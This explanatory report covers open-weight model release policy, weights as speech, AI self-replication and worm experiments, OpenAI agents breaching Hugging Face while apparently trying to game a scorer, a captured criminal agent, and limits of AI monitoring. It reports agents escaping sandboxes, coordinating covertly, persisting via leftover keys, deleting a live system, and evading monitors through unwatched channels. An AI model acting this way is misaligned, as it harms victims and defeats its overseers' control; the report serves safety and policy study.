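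Alibaba's choice is the only one of these that keeps the full model under the developer's control. Tencent and Moonshot instead tried to make the models they released less dangerous, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. That can work better than teaching a model to refuse, because the user has to supply the missing ability rather than just remove a refusal. Xiaojian Li of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI told Bloomberg that it still won't remove all the risk. Someone with the weights might restore part of the ability through further training.

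Ding and Anderson link these changes to the export proposal, and the timing fits, but the companies had other reasons too. In October, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which is more direct evidence of misuse than most tests provide. American developers were also restricting their strongest hacking models. Alibaba may earn more from a flagship model that customers must rent. Z.ai's security review of GLM-5.3 took place in August, two months before the draft, so it was not a response to the draft.

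DeepSeek went further in December 2026 by publishing conditions for its own releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

1. A model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in that area can go out.
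2. A model that matches or beats that reference needs further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval.
3. If a model's abilities reach the global frontier, DeepSeek cannot publish the weights without documented evidence that they fall safely short of its red lines.

DeepSeek must also test the model as downloaders would run it, without the filters on its own servers, which addresses a weakness in many safety evaluations. Judging each area separately also helps, because a model that is mediocre overall might be unusually good at biology.

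Comparing a new model with existing open models makes sense for a single company, because withholding a model prevents little harm if a similar one is already public. But the standard for comparison rises every time somebody publishes a stronger model. Suppose three developers each release a model slightly better at hacking than the last. After a few rounds, each can freely publish abilities that none of them would have released at the start. The red lines limit this only if DeepSeek sets them in absolute terms and keeps to them, and DeepSeek judges its own evidence.

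### Selective bans in the United States

The United States could also restrict only some open-weight models, based on their abilities or where they come from. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, recommended against restricting open weights because it thought the evidence did not yet justify a ban. It proposed that the government watch for warning signs and keep the ability to act.

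A ban based on capability would stop American developers from publishing models above some level of danger. If it came early enough, it could keep the most dangerous American models under their developers' control. It would not affect Chinese releases, and most of the leading open models are Chinese. A universal regime would work only if Beijing applied a similar rule, but China's current draft would make open publication comparatively easy.

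In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China. Such a law could keep Chinese models out of government offices, large companies and American clouds. But criminals and foreign attackers could keep using their copies, while law-abiding defenders would have to give theirs up. Under such a law, for example, Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July 2026.

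A narrower ban on using a model in sensitive systems is easier to defend, because an agency can keep the model off its own computers without controlling every copy. Such a ban is also much less ambitious than stopping the model altogether.

The president might not be able to impose a broad import ban alone. The main law on emergency economic powers excludes trade in "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exclusion in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights count as informational materials. Congress has broader authority. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, largely because of the data the app collected on Americans. A downloaded model running offline sends no data to China, so the government would need a different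 justification for banning it.

### Whether model weights are speech

An American ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. His supporters later printed a version of the source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The State Department allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the same code, and a federal judge sided with the government in 1996.

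Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but officials told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no guarantee of prompt review by a court. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which set the panel's ruling aside, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

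In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did when run.

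People who regard weights as speech can point out that researchers publish them for much the same reasons they publish code, so that others can study them, modify them and build on the results. Anyone who wants to ban publishing weights would then have to explain why a scientist may describe a model in a paper but not share the model itself.

The argument against treating weights as protected speech is that people write and read source code, whereas training produces weights automatically and nobody can read them as an argument or an instruction. Weights look more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and the Bernstein panel left open whether object code deserves the same protection as source code. This difference seems real but may not be decisive, since a digital photograph is also a file of numbers that nobody reads directly.

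Even if model weights count as speech, a ban on releasing them might survive a court challenge. Courts can uphold a restriction aimed at a program's function if it serves an important public interest, has nothing to do with suppressing ideas, and does not burden much more speech than necessary. Preventing attacks on hospitals or power grids would probably count as an important interest, but it would be harder to show that a ban would help. An American ban prevents less harm, and is harder to justify, if an equally capable model is already available from China. If no such model exists yet, the ban could do much more good, but the government would have less evidence of what the banned model would do once released.

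A court might decide the case on procedural grounds before reaching those questions. The letter to Anthropic concerned access to a commercial service and, by the company's account, gave no specific reasons. If officials sent a similar letter to a developer about to publish its weights, the developer could argue, much as Bernstein did, that the officials were using a licensing power without clear standards or prompt review. A statute with a defined capability test, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal would be easier to defend.

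A constitutional limit differs from an exemption lawmakers chose to grant because Congress cannot repeal it with an ordinary law. It differs from a technical obstacle because it applies even when the government knows exactly who is about to publish a model and could easily stop them. It doesn't bind China, whose government could forbid a release that an American court would protect.

The encryption rules had largely failed in practice by the time the courts ruled on them, because the code was short enough to print and many people could write something similar. A model with 2 trillion parameters is too large to print, and only a few companies can train one. A government trying to stop publication would therefore have a better chance than the US government had with PGP, as long as it acted before the release and had jurisdiction over the developer.

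## Experiments and incidents with systems beyond their operators' control

Fines, licences and export orders work by compelling a person or a company. They would do little about an AI system that copied itself from machine to machine with nobody running it. In 2026, researchers produced most of the parts of such a system in laboratories. That year, OpenAI's agents also broke into another company's servers, and a security firm captured the instructions for a criminal agent meant to work without human approval.

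### Copying a model onto another machine

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could, by itself, break into a server, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and start the copy. They gave each agent one prompt and a target server with a single planted flaw. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

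| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
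| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The agents running on closed models installed Qwen rather than copies of themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those models' weights on their own servers. Opus 4.6's 81 per cent therefore measures its skill at installing a model on a captured machine, not its ability to get its own weights out of Anthropic. The Qwen models did copy themselves, but the samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 22 to 47 per cent for the 27B model and from about 10 to 33 per cent for the 122B model, so the smaller model may not be better at replicating.

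Excluding refusals makes sense when the concern is a person who wants the copying to happen, because that person can usually get past them. The rates for all runs are more relevant when the concern is an ordinary user who asks for something foolish.

Air and colleagues also started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself in a chain to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it. In repeated tests with the 122B model, later copies did worse than the first, succeeding 9 per cent of the time at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one in a thousand three-step chains would succeed. With ten independent attempts at each step, about one in four would.

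The targets were easy to attack because they had no defensive software, they stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them, and the prompt specified which machine to attack. Each target also needed graphics chips with enough memory to run the model, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding servers with such chips that are also reachable and badly defended.

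In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine, although nobody had suggested doing so. An agent built on a public model may therefore not need to transfer the weights when it moves to a new machine.

### A worm that plans each attack

A computer worm is malware that spreads by itself. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, relied on one specific flaw, so patching that flaw stopped it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine it encounters.

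Researchers released an AI-driven worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. Its model dated from 2025, ran on a single data-centre chip, and had no extra training for the task. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20, about 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

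Only 44 per cent of takeover attempts succeeded, but the surviving copies could keep trying. The worm also exploited flaws that researchers had made public after the model's training ended, because it could read the published notices. On three machines with such flaws, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Companies often take weeks or months to install a patch, while a worm like this might need only days to start exploiting the flaw.

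It is uncertain how far these results carry over to real networks, because the researchers planted at least one flaw in every machine. They also chose not to give the worm any means of hiding, so the experiment is a poor guide to how long a criminal's version would go unnoticed.

Guan and colleagues write that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical", which goes slightly further than their main experiment. In the seven-day runs, every copy sent its questions to a shared bank of chips that the researchers operated, and switching off that bank would have disabled all of them. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. So the parts of a self-sustaining worm exist, but the long runs did not combine them. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*, noted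 that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. She also quoted David Lie, a University of Toronto professor outside the project, who called it a "wake-up call" and pointed out that the same technology can find and fix flaws.

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attack. The researchers had expected that no barrier inside a machine the worm controlled would reliably contain it, so they put the barriers in the software underneath the virtual machines, where the worm had no access.

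Both studies came after the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concluded in February that AI systems had shown persistence, the ability to keep operating despite attempts to shut them down, only in certain laboratory settings. It judged the gap between those demonstrations and robust persistence to be large, partly because models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require before renting out a machine, and partly because agents lose track of long tasks. The later agents avoided the identity checks by taking over machines instead of renting them. The worm was able to keep going for a week because it stored its findings outside the model and no single copy had to carry out a week-long plan.

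The February conclusion still holds for self-replication, which nobody has confirmed outside a laboratory. But its supporting reasons are weaker than they were.

In both studies the researchers told their agents to spread, so neither shows that AI systems tend to replicate when nobody asks them to. Air and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as models' success at replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. This is reassuring about accidents but not about deliberate release, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes as another way for people to lose control.

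### When a population of copies lasts

Even if a system copies itself, all the copies can eventually stop running. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent would need to keep running without any human support, and describe four levels of independence.

1. A human sponsor pays for the agent's computers and can switch it off.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its own costs, but closing its account with one hosting company still stops it.
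3. The agent copies itself to new hosts, so losing any one of them no longer matters.
4. The agent also changes its own methods when defenders or markets change.

At the third level, persistence depends on a race. The population lasts if λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new copies start running faster than people remove old ones. If each copy makes b new copies a day and defenders remove a share d of the copies each day, a population that starts at N₀ will on average reach

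N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

after t days.

Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.5 new copies per day (b) and defenders remove 0.4 per existing copy per day (d). The population then grows at a net rate of 0.1 per copy per day and doubles about every seven days (ln 2 / 0.1), so a hundred copies become about 2,000 in a month. If defenders remove 0.6 per copy per day, the population halves about every seven days, and a hundred copies fall to about five in a month. In this example, removing copies 50% faster is enough to make the population shrink, even if defenders can never remove every copy at once.

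The formula describes averages, but chance matters a lot when there are few copies. In the standard model of random births and deaths, a population of n copies dies out with probability (d/b)ⁿ if b is greater than d. With the rates given above for a growing population, a population starting from one copy has an 80 per cent chance of dying out, compared with 11 per cent for ten copies and about 1 per cent for twenty. So most single escapes would fail even in conditions where a larger population would last, and an early response is far more valuable than a late one.

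The ratio b/d is the average number of copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it, like the reproduction number of a disease. Air and colleagues found that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. If copies survived for 10 days on average, each would need to make only slightly more than one working copy in that time for their number to grow. How difficult that is depends on how common suitable machines are.

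The replication rate b and the deletion rate d would both change over time. A patch can lower b for every copy at once, and a cloud company can delete all the copies it hosts in an afternoon. Copies also run out of machines with the right chips. But an agent that learned to hide better would lower d. A population might therefore double every week for a month and then collapse, or settle at a level so low that nobody makes the effort to remove it.

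Qu and colleagues expect agents to support themselves, which requires expected revenue to cover all their running costs. The evidence that agents can do this is weak. On one set of realistic freelance projects, the best agent delivered acceptable work 2.5 per cent of the time. Another agent published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week before other expenses. An agent that steals its computing power, as the worm did on captured machines, doesn't need to earn anything.

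### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to measure the full abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents were meant to work alone and without internet access.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
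|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a shared software service during training | An OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access at around this time |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network during ExploitGym | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they already controlled | After a second alert, OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some flaws, then resumed testing on 7 July |
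| 8 July | Found another way onto the internet | OpenAI did not respond |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | A third alert led OpenAI to find the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. OpenAI discovered its link to the attack on 20 July, when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

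That was nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the June alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier signs. Its staff saw the agents leaving one another messages in June, but the managers in charge of incident response did not grasp how much this mattered.

Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems on 13 July but could not reach the models behind the attack. OpenAI, which could switch those models off, did not know at first that it needed to. It blocked the test on 20 July and had shut down almost all work with that family of research models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one last version still running.

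*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an independent account by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and an investigator from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Accounts differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI and Fortune (2026) say they were looking for answers to the test's tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On either account, the attack was a by-product of trying to score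 well, and there is no sign that the agents wanted to escape for its own sake.

METR's evidence also suggests that the attack weakened before anyone stopped it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining runs a day later.

Some of the agents' work outlasted their runs, although not through self-replication. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The habit of leaving messages may also have passed to the research model through training, since it trained during the weeks when other agents were using the message board.

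The models ran on OpenAI's computers even while their programs ran on Hugging Face's, so OpenAI could stop the models. For several weeks, however, it did not properly see what they were doing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents governed by a single organisation from agents that interact across organisations, where no organisation's controls cover the whole system. OpenAI had set up its test on the assumption that one organisation's controls would be enough.

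METR agreed with OpenAI not to examine the company's safeguards or its response, so the dates of the alerts come largely from OpenAI. They are probably accurate, because they are embarrassing for the company. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that in early tests they made attacks on infrastructure over a hundred times rarer.

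One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode a major warning shot that might be the last. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. Both views may be right, because even a fairly cautious attack gave the agents administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

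### The agent that Symantec captured

The case that Symantec published on 21 October 2026 involved criminals from the start. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Symantec had set up a decoy server posing as an unprotected AI service, and that over the summer an attacker tried to use it as the AI model for a hacking agent. The attempt gave Symantec the agent's full instructions.

The agent's instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It was to look for weak targets, steal passwords, install cryptocurrency miners, and reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned. It was also to run on other people's AI models, which saves the attackers money, keeps them anonymous, and prevents providers from banning them.

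Symantec discovered the agent when it reached a Symantec decoy. Nobody seems to know how long the agent had been running by then or how many real victims it had. The decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was supposed to do but not whether it worked. For example, an agent permitted to take 100,000 actions might get stuck after fifty.

Each owner of a hijacked model could remove the agent by securing that model, but no defender could stop the whole operation alone. The people behind it presumably could. Every machine had an owner, but owners who hadn't noticed the intrusion had little practical control. Reinfection was also meant to help the agent survive removal, so it came closer than OpenAI's agent to the race that Qu and colleagues describe. It still had human operators, who were committing ordinary crimes with better tools.

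### Brief escape and independent survival

An agent escapes briefly if it does things that its operator did not allow and would have prevented. It survives independently only if it keeps running after its operator and everyone else who objects have tried to stop it. To do that, it needs computing power that they cannot simply switch off and a way to replace the copies they remove.

| | Palisade's chain | The worm | OpenAI's agents | Symantec's case |
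|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked without step-by-step approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Designed to |
| Ran its model on captured machines | Yes | Only in a separate test | No | Designed to use hijacked models |
| Made working copies of itself | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Outlasted an attempt to remove it | Untested | Untested | Briefly, through files left behind | Unknown |
| Happened outside an experiment on replication | No | No | Yes | Yes |

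OpenAI's agents are confirmed to have escaped briefly. None of the four experiments and incidents is a confirmed case of a system surviving independently, and no such case appears to be public. The two experiments come closest technically, but the researchers could end them at any time. The two incidents happened on real networks, but one depended on OpenAI's computers and the other may never have worked.

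The lack of a known case is fairly good evidence against a large population of self-copying agents, because large models use so much electricity and chip time that the hardware's owners would eventually notice. It is weaker evidence against a few copies on neglected servers. A defender who found one might also mistake it for an ordinary criminal's program, as could have happened with the attack at Hugging Face if nobody had studied the logs.

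### Last-resort countermeasures

If a population of AI systems survived and spread worldwide, removing it one machine at a time might be too slow. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three more drastic options. He found that existing tools may not be effective and that all three options could do serious harm.

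| Option | How it might work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude | The electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids below | It also disables hospitals, water supplies and communications |
| A global internet shutdown | Copies can no longer spread or communicate | It cuts off banks, emergency services and the people fighting the AI |
| Specialised AI programs | They hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power | The programs might themselves get out of control |

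An electromagnetic pulse destroys machines whether or not they hold a copy of the AI system. In 1962 an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. But one explosion affects only part of the world, so covering every continent would take many. Some data centres would survive because of shielding or luck, and a single surviving copy could run again once the power came back. A government would also have to persuade other nuclear powers that it was not attacking them.

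Shutting down the internet would slow the spread of copies but would not remove those already running. It would also slow their removal, because engineers need networks to find infected machines and send out patches. The internet has no central switch and consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, so a full shutdown would need cooperation from governments and companies that might disagree about the danger. Cutting off one infected cloud region is far more realistic and much less disruptive, if someone can find it in time.

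Specialised AI is the only one of the three that could tell an infected machine from a healthy one. But to keep up with its target, it would probably have to enter computers without their owners' permission and spread about as fast, so it would itself meet the persistence condition. Its designers could include an expiry date, but the worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment rewrote its own code when an attack failed, so such a limit might not hold.

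## What monitoring can do without the power to stop a system

Hugging Face could block OpenAI's agents from its own systems, but it had no power over the models behind them. A government would often be in the same position with an open-weight model, a foreign military programme or an agent with no operator. When a government can't prevent a system from acting, it is left with observation-based oversight, which means detecting what the system does, working out where it came from and responding to its effects.

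### Why a monitor is not a barrier

*The Two Boundaries* denies that this counts as governance. The paper compares what a system can do with what its overseers' checks cover, and argues that the two rarely match because different people design them at different times. Suppose a company gives an AI agent an email tool, a database and a web browser, and scans outgoing emails for confidential data. The agent could copy a confidential record from the database into a web address and open that address in the browser. The data would leave the company without the email scanner detecting it.

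More checks would narrow the gap but, according to the paper, never reliably close it. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in mathematical logic, which says that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a property that some programs have and others lack. Obeying a policy is such a property. A monitor may still work well on most of the programs it checks, but nobody can guarantee that it will work on all of them.

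A monitor also cannot prevent an action it detects. Once it can block actions, the paper calls it a governance boundary instead of a monitor, which settles part of the dispute by definition. The argument from probability is harder to dismiss. Suppose a monitor covers 99 per cent of the ways an agent can act, so that each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection. The chance that at least one of n actions escapes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 100 actions that is 63 per cent, and agents often take hundreds of actions on a single task.

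The paper instead recommends a design in which programs can only request actions, and a single checkpoint approves or refuses each request. It acknowledges that developers must build this in from the start, so the design does nothing about operators who do not want their systems controlled.

### Why repetition helps a detector

The same formula gives a very different result when the aim is to notice an agent rather than stop it. A much worse monitor, which catches only 5 per cent of actions, has a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one of 100, and on average makes its first catch at the twentieth action.

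| Number of actions | Monitor with 99% coverage misses at least one | Monitor with 5% coverage catches at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | Almost 100% |

An agent that does a lot is harder to contain but easier to notice, because prevention has to succeed every time, while detection may only need to work once.

However, this calculation overstates the chance of detection because it treats each action as an independent chance to catch the agent. The email scanner in the example would never detect an agent that sent everything through the browser, however many actions it took. If half of all rogue agents used only unmonitored channels, the 5 per cent monitor would catch about half of all the agents within 100 actions and hardly any more after that. Monitoring a second channel would help more than monitoring the first for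 longer.

Someone also has to understand what the monitor detects. OpenAI received alerts about its agents before the Hugging Face break-in but continued the test.

### What a sighting is good for

A warning lets potential victims protect themselves without having to stop the attacker. Hugging Face, for example, replaced stolen credentials, which made the old ones useless to any agent that still had them. Detecting an attack can also reveal the flaw that the attacker used. Once the software's maker fixes the flaw, everyone who installs the fix is safer, no matter who runs the attacking system.

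Detection can also lead an observer who can't stop a system to someone who can. An agent with no operator still runs on machines that have owners, and it reaches other computers through companies that can be located. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that European authorities can in some cases ask online service providers or other third parties to restrict the programming interfaces through which people reach an AI system. The authorities don't need to find the developer to do this.

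How much this helps depends on how many owners respond. In the earlier example of a self-copying agent, each copy made 0.5 new copies a day. Suppose defenders find 0.8 copies per existing copy per day. If the machines' owners delete half of the copies found, the removal rate is 0.4 and the population grows. If they delete three-quarters, the rate is 0.6 and the population shrinks. Defenders could get the same improvement by finding copies faster, so detection and cooperation partly substitute for each other.

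Attributing an attack to an AI agent is harder than attributing it to a human. *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped control, notes that an agent has no ideology or associates for an investigator to trace. Investigators can at first trace it to the laboratory that built it, the training that shaped it and the company that deployed it, but this becomes harder as the agent moves to machines of its own. They also have to establish the source of any strange activity, which might be a misaligned agent, a person using one, an ordinary program in unusual conditions or a company staging the activity.

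Asking the agent to explain itself may not help. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that a model's account of its reasoning can be plausible without being true.

If investigators can trace an agent to a person, monitoring may deter others. Someone who expects a penalty ten times as large as the gain has no reason to go ahead once the chance of identification and punishment exceeds one in ten. But the threat works only if an authority can punish that person afterwards and the person knows that somebody is watching. The threat does little against developers whose government protects them, and there is no good reason to expect it to work on an agent with no operator.

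### Open-source intelligence for loss of control

Open-source intelligence is the collection and analysis of information available without covert access, such as company filings, satellite images, internet registries and social media. Journalists and arms-control analysts have used it for years. *Signals in the Noise* examines whether the same methods could find AI systems that operate outside human control. For the paper, a small team spent 12 weeks reviewing the literature and interviewing 14 specialists, including security engineers, investigators and AI safety researchers.

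The study considers two kinds of system. One escapes from its developer and gathers computing power and money. The other has legitimate access to an institution, such as a defence ministry's supply network, and gradually stops doing what people there intended. The study rates twelve observable traces by how feasible each is to detect and how much detecting it would reveal. The following six show the range.

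| Trace | Feasibility | Value | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with AI systems that users post publicly | High | High | Limited to what users notice and choose to share |
| Far more work than the task needs, or great skill used on a trivial target | High | High | The observer must know what the task was |
| Network traffic to companies that run the best models | Medium | High | Ordinary use looks similar |
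| Unexpected connections, or copies appearing on new machines | Low, but high with legal access to data | High | Most of the records are private |
| Changes in an institution's purchasing, budgets and filings | High | Medium | People may have caused the changes |
| Activity at a pace or for a length of time no human could manage | Medium | Low | An agent can easily imitate a human schedule |

These ratings are informed guesses, since the study had no confirmed case of a rogue AI system to test them against.

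The evidence is strongest for monitoring posted conversations. A British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that collected more than 183,000 transcripts. *Signals in the Noise* reports that the observatory found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, about 0.4 per cent of the total, and that the monthly number rose 4.9-fold. In one case an agent published a hostile article about a software developer who had rejected its code. Some of the increase may come from more people using agents or posting about their odd behaviour. The incidents also mostly involve systems that somebody was using and could switch off. This kind of monitoring is likely to miss criminals who run downloaded models at home, because they are unlikely to post their transcripts.

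Excessive work can suggest that an attacker is an agent, because humans get tired. One interviewee said a person might disguise a single function and rename a few variables, while an agent might disguise the entire program. All three specialists who assessed the behavioural signs thought excessive work was the most reliable, and none trusted timing much. One agent had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but another could pause overnight. Excessive work may not remain useful as a clue for any longer than timing, because somebody could also tell an agent to do less.

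What an outsider can observe depends heavily on where the agent runs. If a company runs its own agent in the cloud, an outsider will probably see nothing unless the company leaks something, for instance through a badly configured dashboard. If a software vendor builds the agent into its product, the vendor can compare the agent's activity across hundreds of clients, but each client sees only its own part. An agent that runs on a local machine but queries a remote model connects regularly to the model's provider. If both the agent and the model are local, they leave almost no external traces, according to the study.

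One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, said that watching traffic to model providers was the most reliable detection strategy available. The best models need at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, so most agents have to send their queries to one of a few companies. But many legitimate developers send traffic to the same companies, so only unusual volume or timing would stand out. Another interviewee dismissed models that run on cheap consumer machines as "really not that smart". That is less reassuring now that Guan and colleagues' worm has worked using a model on one data-centre chip.

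Traffic monitoring works best on agents that a provider can already stop by closing an account. It is still useful in those cases, because the provider may not know that the account needs closing. It would reveal very little about an agent running an open-weight model on captured hardware, and no provider can switch off that kind of agent.

*Signals in the Noise* argues that monitoring should give priority to systems inside institutions, because current models already have the abilities such systems would need. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine task, decided to delete and rebuild a live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. Security tools that look for intruders are little help in such cases, because the agent is authorised to use the system. Outsiders might notice an institution buying from fewer and fewer suppliers, or spending money in ways that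 don't match its stated plans. Analysts can compare this behaviour with public records, which often go back decades. Information about these systems is also the most valuable, because the institution can usually turn them off once it realises something is wrong.

### Decoys, incident reports and agent identifiers

A decoy server looks like a vulnerable machine but has no real users, so nearly any contact with it is suspicious, and false alarms are much rarer than with most other methods. An agent is also more likely to hit a decoy as it probes more machines. If one exposed machine in a thousand is a decoy, an agent that probes 2,000 at random has an 86 per cent chance of touching at least one. A decoy can record the method of attack, and Symantec's even captured a criminal agent's instructions. But decoys won't detect an agent that chooses its targets carefully, recognises the trap or never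 attacks anyone.

Incident reporting relies on people to notice harm and tell somebody. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents if they can establish a causal link to the system or model. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that this link is difficult to establish for AI agents, because the harm may come from a combination of the model, an outside tool and the permissions a customer granted, and each of several companies may hold only part of the evidence. European lawmakers have also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

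A report does not always lead to action. The EU AI Act requires authorities to respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, for example with a recall, but lets the European Commission decide whether to intervene against a general-purpose model. Providers of high-risk systems must investigate such incidents, but no specific rule requires them to send regulators the results. The Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff across six units in late 2025, while METR, which focuses only on the risks of agents, had 30. Staff who can understand a complicated report are expensive. METR offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles, while the AI Office offers $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles.

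The larger gap is that reports from providers leave out agents that have no provider and most use of downloaded models. The Act's other channels include citizen complaints, protected whistleblower reports and alerts from a scientific panel. Public incident databases accept reports about any system. For an agent on a private machine, a report from someone who dealt with it may be the only outside evidence that it exists. But according to *Signals in the Noise*, no government or company has committed to investigating the reports people file in these databases.

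Agent identifiers would make some of this monitoring easier. These are labels that agents present to websites, companies or other agents, like a car's number plate. An identifier could let a bank distinguish a customer's authorised agent from an unknown program, or let an investigator link several victims' complaints to the same agent. Developers can also mark a model's output so that other systems can detect that an AI produced it.

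Only cooperative agents carry accurate identifiers, and an agent can omit its identifier or copy another's. A missing identifier means nothing when few legitimate agents use them, but becomes suspicious when nearly all do. A website could then refuse to deal with agents that lack one, which would help control access to the site but wouldn't stop the agents themselves.

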